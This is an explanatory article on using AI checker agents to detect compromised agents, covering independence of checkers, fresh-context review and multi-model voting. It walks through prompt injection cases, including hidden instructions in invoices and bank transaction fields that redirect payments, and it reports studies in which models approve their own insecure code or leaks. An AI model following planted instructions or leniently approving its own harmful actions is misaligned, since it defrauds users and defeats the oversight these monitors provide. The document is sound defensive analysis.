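# AI agents that check other agents for compromise, and how independent the checker must be

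## How a detector, a verifier and a responder work together

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes actions as well as writing text. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, identifies an agent by four features: it takes in information from its surroundings, keeps track of its state between steps, makes and carries out plans, and changes something outside itself, either through a tool (a browser, a file store, a payment system) or by messaging another agent. Two or more agents that talk to each other or work on shared material form a multi-agent system. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, uses "multi-agent security" to mean the study of threats that arise or worsen when such agents interact.

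One way to counter those threats is to add agents that monitor the one doing the task. A detector looks for signs that somebody has taken over the working agent, a verifier checks the detector, and a responder acts when an alarm turns out to be real. How well this protects the system depends on how often the checkers err on the same cases, and researchers disagree about what is needed to prevent these shared errors.

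### How an agent comes to serve somebody else

A company might use an agent to read its inbox, match invoices to orders and pay suppliers. The agent is compromised if it has begun to serve an attacker's goal, or some other goal that nobody with authority gave it.

The best-known way to compromise an agent is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads in the same context, the text it works from when answering, so it can mistake a line in an invoice for an instruction from its employer. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an example from a test at the digital bank Bunq. (Vissers and Van hamme's company, Blue41, sells protection for AI agents, so they have an interest in the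 story.) The attacker sends the victim two euro cents and writes instructions in the transfer's description field. When the victim later asks the bank's assistant for a list of recent transactions, the assistant reads the description and replies with a phishing message inside the bank's own app.

The payments agent example closely resembles real fraud. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and contained invoices for around $88,000, a made-up reply chain and an expiring discount. To a person they looked like ordinary invoice fraud, but they also contained an instruction that did not show on the screen and that an agent could read. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July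 the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) covers phishing emails that target both the human reader and the AI assistant.

In one slower route that Chu lists, an agent picks up a document in a routine web search, the document corrupts its long-term memory, and the damage appears weeks later in an unrelated session. A compromised sub-agent can also pass bad instructions to peers that trust it, and a tool server that looks legitimate can hide instructions in its tool descriptions. An agent can even drift into unauthorised behaviour without an attacker.

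### Why nobody reads every action

If the payments agent takes a thousand actions a day, a person who spends a minute reading each one would need almost seventeen hours to get through them. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) likewise argue that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agents that write software, so people have to inspect evidence about the code instead of the code itself.

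More staff would be of limited help. Chu notes that a combination of actions can cause harm even if the agent had permission to take each one. For example, an agent that is allowed to read email, look up a calendar and send replies could send the calendar to a stranger. In the invoice campaign, a reviewer reading the email in a mail program would not have seen the hidden instruction.

### One payment, three roles

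Suppose one of those invoices reaches the payments agent. The hidden text gives a new bank account for a familiar supplier, and the agent drafts an $88,000 payment to that account.

The detector receives the draft before any money moves. It has the payee, the amount and the email that prompted the agent to act. It finds that the account appears on no earlier invoice and raises an alarm. To decide this, it might use a fixed rule (flag any new account above some amount), ask a language model whether the payment fits the task, or do both.

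The verifier decides whether to believe the alarm. A good verifier looks up the supplier's account in the company's own records and ignores the account information in the email. It should also test the detector. It can check a sample of the payments that raised no alarm, and occasionally insert a fake fraud with a known answer (a seeded test) to see whether the detector catches it. Without these tests, the company can't tell whether a week without alarms means there was no fraud or the detector has stopped working.

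The responder acts once the verifier confirms the alarm. It can block the payment, cut the agent off from the bank or call a person. How much of this it should do alone is a separate dispute.

Published systems divide these jobs in different ways. He, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested their monitor, *SentinelAgent*, on an email assistant much like the one above, with one agent to sort the mail, one to summarise it and one to write replies. An event monitor collects each message and tool call, an analyzer judges them, and a third module grades and sends out alerts. In one test attack, a malicious email fooled the sorting agent into passing it straight to the reply writer, which then sent the attacker's content in the user's name. The analyzer had three signs of the attack: the message took the wrong path through the system, the email contained instructions, and the reply was going to an unauthorised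 address.

When the analyzer finds a suspicious path but no single suspicious step, it rechecks the same trace with the same detection models, set to a stricter threshold. If it still finds nothing, it refers the case to a person. He and colleagues assume that the monitor itself stays uncompromised.

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, comes closer to the full set of roles. Every tool call by the working agent produces a signed receipt in a log. Small "Audit Agents", some of them rule-based and some of them models, compare the log with a written specification of what the agent may do, and when the score drops too low they alert a component called the Verifier Stack. That component can require the working agent to explain itself, and it compares the explanation with the receipts. A Controller and Remediator can then block tools or pause the agent. What the Verifier Stack tests is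 the working agent's story, though. Nothing in the design puts a comparable question to the Audit Agents. (Gupta's measurements deserve some caution too. Across 150 test episodes, the results table has detection time falling from 21.8 seconds under simple log monitoring to 11.9, which is nearly half, while the text puts the improvement at 12.4%.)

A third arrangement saves money by auditing fewer actions. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), rules select which pending actions a language model audits. If the model flags an agent, the framework blocks the action, shuts the agent down and writes an incident report, with no verifier checking the flag before the shutdown.

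### The Sentinel and Coordinator agents

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, September 2025) proposes a design for agents, possibly from several vendors, that exchange messages in a common channel. Sentinel Agents watch the channel. A Coordinator Agent writes the security policies, gives them to the Sentinels and receives their alerts. A November 2026 revision supplies error rates.

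A Sentinel's position determines what it can see and do. As a "sidecar", it runs beside one agent, sees that agent's messages, and can stop or alter them before they go out. As a proxy, it sits in the path of all traffic and can filter it. As a continuous listener, it sees everything in the channel but can only report, not block. The Coordinator sees the alerts, and the design allows it to revoke an agent's access or isolate the agent. It can also ask several Sentinels to check a claim and compare their answers, though Gosmar and Dahl intend this mainly for catching made-up facts.

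The prototype listens to messages and checks each one against a few fixed text patterns, then for bursts (more than eight messages from one sender in ten seconds), and then with a language model that scores the risk. Alerts go to the Coordinator, any live dashboards, and the common channel, where every participant can read them, presumably including the agent concerned. The Coordinator may then quarantine the sender, which means that its relay drops the sender's messages. This would be a weak remedy for the payments agent, because blocking its messages in a chat channel would not remove its access to the bank.

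The first version of the work ran 162 synthetic attacks through a travel-planning scenario and did not count false alarms. The revision used 1,000 messages, half of them attacks. Using Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model that runs on a laptop, the Sentinel caught 83.8% of the attacks and flagged 11.4% of the legitimate messages. It averaged 9.5 seconds per message, which is fast enough for monitoring alongside a live conversation but too slow if each message must wait for the check.

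Those rates are a good reason to add a verifier. Suppose 10 of the payments agent's 1,000 daily actions are compromised. At the Sentinel's rates, the detector would catch about 8 of them and raise about 113 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in fourteen would be real. (The true ratio would probably be better, since Gosmar and Dahl wrote the legitimate messages to be confusing.) A responder that acted on every alarm would mostly block legitimate actions.

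Yet the design effectively has no verifier. The revision acknowledges that "the Sentinels themselves are not monitored" and proposes a protocol through which each Sentinel reports its own state. This would reveal a crash or a stall, but would do little to detect a Sentinel that runs normally and has been manipulated into concluding that nothing is wrong.

### What two agents can share

Adding a verifier only helps if it does not fail along with the detector, and two agents that look separate on a diagram can have a great deal in common:

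- Model weights. The two are the same model running twice, and text that misleads one will often mislead the other.
- Model family. The models differ but come from one developer and share a design or a training history. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) warns that a verifier from the same family as the model it checks shares its blind spots, meaning the kinds of error it fails to catch however often it looks. The same goes for a shared prompt style or shared training data.
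- Prompt. If the same standing instructions go to both and never mention changed bank details, neither has been told to look for them.
- Context. The verifier reads the working agent's conversation, and with it the agent's reasons for thinking the payment is fine. Any planted instruction comes along too.
- Input data. Both look up the supplier in the same place. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, give the case of an approval that somebody has revoked while two separate interfaces, fed from one out-of-date copy, still show it as valid. Two different models can then agree to go ahead, and both are wrong for the same reason.
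- Logs. Both judge from one record of what happened, so a false record misleads both. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* sets this problem aside by assuming that attackers cannot alter or delete entries.
- Credentials. If the checker runs under the working agent's account, whoever takes over the account may be able to switch the checker off or answer in its place.
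- Operator. One team, or one controlling program, sets up both. Sion and April ask that the party under review should not be able to call, configure or stop its own verifier, and that the verifier should gain nothing from a pass.

When two agents share credentials or an operator, one break-in or one bad decision by a manager can disable both. Unlike the other problems, this one need not cause extra mistakes in normal operation.

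### Independence, and what its absence costs

Two checkers are statistically independent if they make mistakes on the same cases no more often than expected by chance. People often call checkers independent because they run in separate processes, on separate machines or under separate contracts, but that describes only how they are deployed. Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently developed versions of a program still failed in correlated ways.

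Suppose there are 10 compromised actions a day and each of two checkers misses 20% of them. That rate is plausible, since the Gemma-based Sentinel missed 40 of 200 prompt injections. Either checker can stop an action, so an attack succeeds only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, both miss 4% of the actions (20% of 20%), and an average of 0.4 a day get through. If they make identical errors, the second checker adds nothing and 2 a day get through.

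Real pairs fall somewhere between, and the error correlation r says where. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for getting reliable results from groups of agents, defines it for two agents with the same error rate. Write m for the miss rate. Take the probability that both miss, subtract m², which is what chance alone would give, and divide by m(1−m), the variance of a single checker's misses. Turned round, the definition gives the quantity one actually wants:

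joint miss rate = m² + r·m(1−m)

With m at 0.2, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 0.16 times r. If the correlation r is 0.5, the total is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, or 1.2 missed actions a day, three times as many as if the misses were independent.

| Error correlation r | Both miss | Missed per day, of 10 | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.4 | 80% |
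| 0.25 | 8% | 0.8 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.2 | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 2 | 0% |

The table includes a row for 0.25 because *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of about that size between models judging the same claims. Even this modest correlation doubles the number of attacks that get past both the detector and the verifier.

The last column matters most to someone buying a second checker, because it shows how that checker performs on attacks the first one missed. Tested alone, the second checker catches 80% of attacks in every row, but at a correlation of 0.5 it catches fewer than half of those the first one missed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly argues that a verifier should be judged by how often it accepts the errors actually made by the agent it checks, and that a judge built on a different model helps only to the extent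 that its errors differ from the agent's.

The correlation r between two checkers can also vary with the kind of task. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), in which panels of models certify changes to computer infrastructure, defines r separately for each domain and treats validators from one model family as highly correlated, up to r = 1, unless there is better evidence. Two checkers might fail independently on clumsy fraud but together on a well-written fraudulent invoice, and an average over both would hide the difference.

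Gosmar and Dahl's results show that two very different checkers, a list of fixed text patterns and a language model, can still miss the same attacks. The patterns caught 130 of the 500 attacks, but the Gemma model had already caught all of those, so the patterns caught none of the 81 attacks it missed. The correlation between their misses is roughly 0.26 (for unequal miss rates, the m(1−m) in the formula becomes the product of the two standard deviations). Part of this correlation is an artefact, because most of the attacks labelled medium and hard lacked the wording the patterns look for. With a more cautious model, Qwen3 8B, the patterns and the burst and sequence checks together caught 59 attacks that the model had missed.

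The calculation assumes that either checker can stop an action. Suppose instead that the verifier sees only the detector's alarms and can dismiss them. If their errors are independent, the detector misses 2 of the 10, the verifier wrongly dismisses 1.6 of the other 8, and 3.6 get through. That is worse than using the detector alone, but the company gets fewer false alarms. To reduce misses as well, the verifier has to check some of the actions the detector passed.

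There are three views on how to keep checkers from making the same errors. The first is that a separate context is enough, so even the same model can do the checking if it starts fresh. Sion and April support this with a study of seeded software faults, in which a fresh context improved detection and a model from another provider added nothing. The second is that the checkers must be different models, preferably from different families as *The Six Sigma Agent* advises, because copies of one model tend to repeat its mistakes. The third is that the checker must work by a different method, such as applying a fixed rule or consulting a separate source of evidence. Tests by Zheng and colleagues support this view, since an independent source cut wrongful approvals by 40.9 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for a different model.

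## The view that a separate context is enough

A company that wants a checker for its payments agent could open a second session with the model that runs the agent. The new session would have an empty history, its own instructions (such as to watch for changed bank details), and only the evidence somebody chose for it, such as the employee's request and the drafted payment. People who think this is enough believe that a model checks its own work badly mainly because of the conversation it is in. If they are right, a new session fixes most of the problem, and the company can choose its checker on ability alone.

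### The same action inside and outside the conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. They asked ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions, and varied where each action appeared in the chat transcript. Each turn in a transcript is labelled as the user's or the model's. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's turn in a new context. In the "previous turn" format, the transcript presented the action as something the model had just done, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

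One test used bug reports from real software projects. The model wrote a fix and rated its correctness, and the project's own test suite determined whether the fix worked. Khullar and colleagues scored the ratings by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the checker rates a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen broken one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect checker scores 1.

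In the bug-fixing test, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from about 1 in 100 in a fresh context to 11 in 100 in the same-turn format. The AUROC fell because the model's favouritism raised the ratings of broken fixes more than those of working ones. If every rating had risen by the same amount, the order would not have changed, and a stricter threshold would have solved the problem.

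In a test closer to the payments agent's case, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code files telling the model to write insecure code, then asked it to assess the code in the cases where it had obeyed. In one setting, the model was five times more likely to approve the bad code when the conversation presented it as the model's own. Some individual ratings changed much more. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

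Naming the author had little effect on the ratings. A given model's average rating of the insecure code typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt attributed the code to that model, to another model or to nobody. Ratings depended on the combination of where the action appeared in the transcript and whether the model had actually written it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated fixes by GPT-5, the AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the fixes as Claude Sonnet 4's own.

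Testing a self-checking agent on prepared examples, including seeded tests, therefore understates this bias. The agent did not write those examples, so the bias mostly disappears during the test and returns when the agent checks its own work.

Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias. Moving the transcript and the action into a new context does, and Khullar and colleagues describe this as relatively easy. However, their tasks were short and simple, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Their results therefore don't establish how large the bias would be at the end of a day-long session with a current model.

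*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a related gap by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, then letting the model continue. The gap averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. It measures the relative drop in success rate when the error is in the model's answer instead of the user's message, not the share of its own errors that a model misses. For example, a model that recovered from 60% of the errors in the user's message and 21% of the same errors in its own answer would have a gap of 65%.

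The models clearly had the knowledge to find many of these mistakes. Simply adding the word "Wait" after the model's error cut the gap by 89.3%. But none of the 14 was a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers, and the reasoning models Tsui tried had little or no gap. Most agents now run on reasoning models, so the 64.5% probably does not carry over to them. (Khullar and colleagues did find their bias in reasoning models. Rating a finished action may simply be a different task from rescuing a half-finished answer.)

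Another experiment found much less benefit from a fresh session. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors the reviewer found with the share of its reports that were correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, not significantly different from the 27.1% for a review in the original conversation. Only a second review in the original conversation did clearly worse, at 21.7%.

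An earlier version of the paper also reported an advantage over the single review, but Song withdrew that claim after finding a batch of records that might not have been genuine model output. The experiment also used errors added after the model had finished its work, not the model's own mistakes. Khullar and colleagues found the bias to be weakest in that situation.

### Why the best model might be the best checker

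If the conversation is the main problem, there is no reason to rule out using the agent's own model as the checker, and it may well be the most capable one available. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model that falls for planted instructions can still be useful for spotting them.

PromptArmor puts a guard model between the agent and the material its tools return. The guard checks each item for injected instructions and copies out any it finds. A program then deletes the matching text, and the agent continues with the rest. Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 attack scenarios in banking, travel and office work. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, at least one of four standard attacks succeeded in 54.53% of cases without a guard, and in none when GPT-4.1 was also the guard. The guard missed 0.13% of the contaminated items and flagged 0.56% of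 the clean ones.

The agent and the guard are doing different jobs. The agent is trying to finish a task, and the planted text looks like part of it. The guard only has to notice an instruction that doesn't belong. (It still has to read the hostile text, which carries a risk of its own.)

The checker's ability made a large difference. GPT-3.5 as the guard missed 15.74% of contaminated items and flagged 11.24% of clean ones. In the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model made almost no errors of either kind, while the 8-billion-parameter model missed 26.59% of contaminated items, or 15.78% with reasoning switched on. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 62.57% of clean items without reasoning and missed 75.71% of contaminated ones with reasoning. DataSentinel, a purpose-built detector, missed 48.78%. Replacing a strong checker with a weak one just to have a different model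 would therefore be a mistake.

Separate instructions matter too. GPT-3.5 did not recognize the term "prompt injection" and missed 60.24% of the contaminated items. When Shi and colleagues added a definition to its instructions, the same model with the same evidence made about three quarters fewer misses but raised many more false alarms.

*A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) offers weaker support. In one design, a coordinator agent reads the user's message and refuses anything that looks like an attack before the main model receives it. In the other, the main model answers and a guard agent checks the answer before it goes out. Attacks on two older, small models succeeded 20% to 30% of the time without these agents and never with them.

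However, the experiment used only 55 distinct attacks, and half of its 400 runs had the defence switched off. A simple rule-based filter, using patterns drawn from the same attack collection, also stopped every attack. Because every defence scored perfectly, the experiment can't show that the extra agents did anything a short list of rules would not.

A second supplier also has drawbacks. The company would have to send its invoices and bank details to another firm, where they could also leak, and maintain another contract and integration. Models from other developers can also raise false alarms because they lack relevant knowledge. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same 30 pieces of work to reviewers from OpenAI and Google. By a rough keyword count, 187 of their 1,995 false alarms came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of those, the reviewer flagged a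 feature or tool as nonexistent, apparently because it belonged to the original model's developer.

### What auto mode's checker is allowed to see

The best-documented product that takes this approach is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, they tended to stop paying close attention. Auto mode gives the approval decisions to a checker from the agent's own model family.

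It has two layers. The first is a scan of whatever the agent's tools bring back, such as files, web pages and command output. If something looks like an injection, the scan leaves the text in place but adds a warning to the agent's context. The second is a classifier that decides whether to allow an action before it runs. It checks most actions, including shell commands and web requests, but not file reads or edits inside the project folder.

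The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact commands the agent is trying to run. Anthropic strips out everything the agent has written in its own words, because an agent can produce a persuasive excuse for a bad command, such as a claim that the user approved it earlier. Anthropic also strips out the tool results, because planted instructions enter through them.

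Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs those results. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's secret keys to a stranger's web address, and the agent does so. That action looks wrong whether or not the classifier has read the file.

That argument is weaker for the payments agent. The classifier would receive the employee's message ("pay this month's invoices") and a transfer of $88,000 to some account number. A transfer to a fraudster looks much like a transfer to a supplier, and the classifier can't read the email that would show where the number came from. Anthropic accepts a similar loss of information. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

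Anthropic also tested the classifier with other evidence. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made it do worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest cases but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. So more evidence isn't always better, but the user's own words were worth including.

The classifier works in two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. The second looks only at what the first flagged and reasons before it decides.

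| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreach missed (of 52) | Synthetic data theft missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass has almost no independence from the first, since it uses the same model and the same input and only the final instruction differs. Yet it dismissed about 95% of the first pass's false alarms and only about 11% of its correct alarms about overreach. Dismissing those correct alarms led to more misses, as happens with any verifier that can only dismiss alarms.

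At these rates, a payments agent with 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them compromised, would produce about 8 correct alarms and 4 false ones, where the Gemma-based Sentinel would produce 113 false ones. (The rates come from coding, so this is only a rough comparison, and 52 cases is a small sample.)

Anthropic published further tests in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which covered the change for most individual and team plans. In these tests, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and at some point the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

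The human testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. They caught 13.6% overall, so they did worse on the commands where a second checker would be most useful, even though people and language models are very different kinds of checker. The study doesn't cover careful review, because the testers were working in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Anthropic itself still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems.

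Two outside firms also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, supplied synthetic attacks, and Anthropic's improvements in response cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Most of the improvement came from giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. These facts restore some of the judgement the classifier had lost, without relying on the agent's account of the repository.

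Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence for the checker, because attacks on the same models without it succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average.

The same test is more informative about OpenAI's version. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs inside a restricted area and has to ask before acting outside it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, those requests go to a separate reviewer agent, which returns a decision and its reasons. A post in the forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high* describes the reviewer as a Codex agent with a narrower job.

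Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more than two thirds less often with Auto-review, a checker from the same developer, than with full access (5.83% versus 19.03%). A competitor paid for that test, and OpenAI has since released a newer version. OpenAI reports that Auto-review approves around 99% of what it examines, but a buyer can't infer much from that figure without knowing how many of those requests deserved approval.

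### What a fresh context leaves in place

The main objection is that a separate context stops a model from favouring its own earlier work but does not fill the gaps in its knowledge. A model that takes a convincing letterhead as proof that an invoice is genuine will probably make the same mistake when it checks the work in a new context.

The best evidence for the objection comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. The checker received only the problem and the proposed answer, so even a model checking its own answer did not see the conversation in which it had produced that answer.

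Lu and colleagues measured how much a checker helps by its "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a model is right 70% of the time and 80% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain is 10 percentage points.

Self-checking gave the smallest gains, and checking by a model from a different family gave the largest. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the ones it was judging, the more often it accepted wrong answers. Stronger models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, which is evidence against the idea that the best model is its own best checker.

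Part of the reason may be harmless, since two of the strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, already rechecked their work while solving (in 96% and 73% of their answers), which left fewer errors for a checker to find. The type of problem also mattered. Checkers helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles, where confirming an answer can be much easier than finding one. They helped least with factual recall, where confirming an answer takes the same knowledge as finding it, as it does when checking whether an account number belongs to a supplier.

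Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that a separate context is least able to fix. They asked a model the same question 16 times and selected the cases in which it gave the same wrong answer every time. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but no fewer of these. When four models judged their own answers, the AUROC for these consistent errors was between 0.53 and 0.75, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 for errors that varied between attempts. Llama3.1-70B, which comes from a different developer than Qwen2.5-14B, consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

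Besides the planted errors, Tsui collected mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if they came from a user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a minimum for how many errors a model has the knowledge to fix, but it also means that a company relying on a fresh session would have missed around nine in ten of these mistakes.

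Defenders of a fresh context can reply that a different model doesn't reliably do better. In Song's comparison, the best outside reviewer, GPT-5.4, scored an F1 of 32.3% against 28.6% for a fresh session of the original model, not a significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model, scored 24.0%. Tan and colleagues also found that size could matter more than family. They trained small classifiers on the internal states of various models to detect errors that Qwen2.5-7B makes consistently. Classifiers using Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family, reached an AUROC of 0.869, close to the 0.874 for Llama3.1-70B, while those using a small model from either family reached about 0.81.

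The reply is weaker when the company can run two checks. One fresh review by the original model plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original model. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so Song could not separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a better one.

How well a separate context works for catching compromised agents depends largely on which errors are more common, those a fresh context prevents or those the checker shares with the agent. PromptArmor's results suggest that strong models can recognise a standard injection when they check for it in a fresh context. Auto mode's misses look more like shared errors. In most of those Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the command as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. A request to "clean up"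 some proposed code, for example, does not give permission to overwrite its history. The agent had apparently interpreted the request just as broadly, and the classifier made the same mistake without seeing the agent's reasoning. Anthropic did not report whether another developer's model would have interpreted it differently.

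## The view that several different models should vote

If one developer's model treats an instruction to "clean up" as permission to overwrite a project's history, another developer's model might not. A company can't know in advance which model will judge a given action correctly, so it could have several review the action and go ahead only if enough of them approve. Supporters of this design take much of its logic from Byzantine fault tolerance, a computer system's ability to keep working when some of its parts behave arbitrarily, including by sending false information.

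### Why three generals fail and four succeed

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, put the question as a story. Generals of the Byzantine army surround a city and can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. One general, the commander, orders the others (the lieutenants) to attack or retreat. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. (The three had already published the main result in 1980. Lamport later wrote that the main reason for the new paper was to give the problem its new name.)

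Three generals cannot guarantee this if one is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said "retreat". One of the other two is lying, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 must attack, because a loyal commander ordered it. If the commander is lying, Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages and so must still attack. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat if ordered to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore split the two loyal lieutenants by sending them different orders.

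With four generals, the lieutenants can take a vote. The commander sends the order to all three, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true versions and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they received, so they end up with the same three versions and make the same decision.

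Lamport and colleagues showed that, in general, coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals, which means seven for two traitors and ten for three. The proof builds on the fact that three generals can't cope with one traitor. Suppose six generals had a method that coped with two traitors. Three generals could use it by each acting as two of the six. One traitor among the three would then control only two of the six, which the method could handle. Three generals could therefore cope with one traitor, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

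The bound depends on traitors being able to misreport what somebody else said. If the generals sign their orders and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, three generals are enough to cope with one traitor, because a commander who sends two different orders has signed both. The problem is even easier for a company whose checkers all report to one trusted program, because the program counts the same votes for everybody and two honest checkers can outvote one liar.

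### The assumption that at most f fail

Even with signatures and a trusted program, voting still assumes that at most f participants fail. If seven checkers run on one model and the wording of an invoice fools that model, all seven fail, and no way of counting their votes will help.

Suppose each of seven checkers misses 20% of attacks, and a majority decides. The panel misses only 3.3% of attacks if the checkers' errors are independent, but 20%, the same as one checker, if they are copies that always err together. Even with independent errors, an assumption that at most two of the seven will miss an attack would be wrong about 15% of the time. Engineers who build fault-tolerant servers try to keep failures independent by running different software on each machine, with different passwords and administrators. Using models from several developers applies the same idea to checkers.

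Bad input can also defeat the vote, even when every checker works properly. Lamport and colleagues pointed out that if a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless value, their solution can only ensure that every processor uses that same value. They also required that a few traitors should not be able to make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but did not try to define what makes a plan bad. So seven uncompromised checkers that all take the supplier's new account number from the forged email could unanimously approve the fraud.

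### Tests with language models

Researchers have since tested language models in the role of the generals. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), seven agents each answered a question, read the answers of neighbouring agents, and then revised their own. With six of the seven labelled malicious, the group still got between seven and nine of ten arithmetic problems right, depending on which agents could communicate. The classical limit is two traitors among seven, and according to the paper, language-model agents often exceed it.

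However, the six "malicious" agents had the same instructions as the one honest agent, so they were not trying to deceive anybody. They ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, while the honest agent ran on the stronger GPT-4o-mini. The researchers picked problems that stronger models tended to solve and weaker ones tended to get wrong, but GPT-3.5-turbo often solved them. When every agent could read every other agent's answer, 44 of the 70 first answers were correct. The honest agent can have given at most 10 of these, so the "malicious" agents were right at least 34 times out of 60.

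The weaker model did worse on ten questions that tested whether a model could tell a harmless request from a dangerous one. Across all agents, 23% to 34% of first answers were correct. The group was right on nine questions in the best layouts and on one in the worst, where every message went through a weak agent at the centre.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues also proposed a voting method that gives more weight to confident agents. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested how this method performs when an agent lies about its confidence. In their alternative, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. It discards the lowest-scoring answers, up to a fixed number and only if they score below its own, then revises its answer using the rest.

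One test gave 100 maths problems to four stronger agents, two weaker ones and an adversary that always claimed full confidence. When all seven could communicate, the stronger agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 50% if answers were weighted by each agent's stated confidence, but only to 78% if the agents did their own scoring. So a voting rule should not let a checker set the weight of its own vote.

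Lee and colleagues also tested four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol alongside three adversaries, which is more adversaries than the classical bound allows for seven participants. The honest agents solved every problem before they exchanged any messages, but after six rounds their accuracy fell to 93% with their own scoring and to 10% with confidence weighting.

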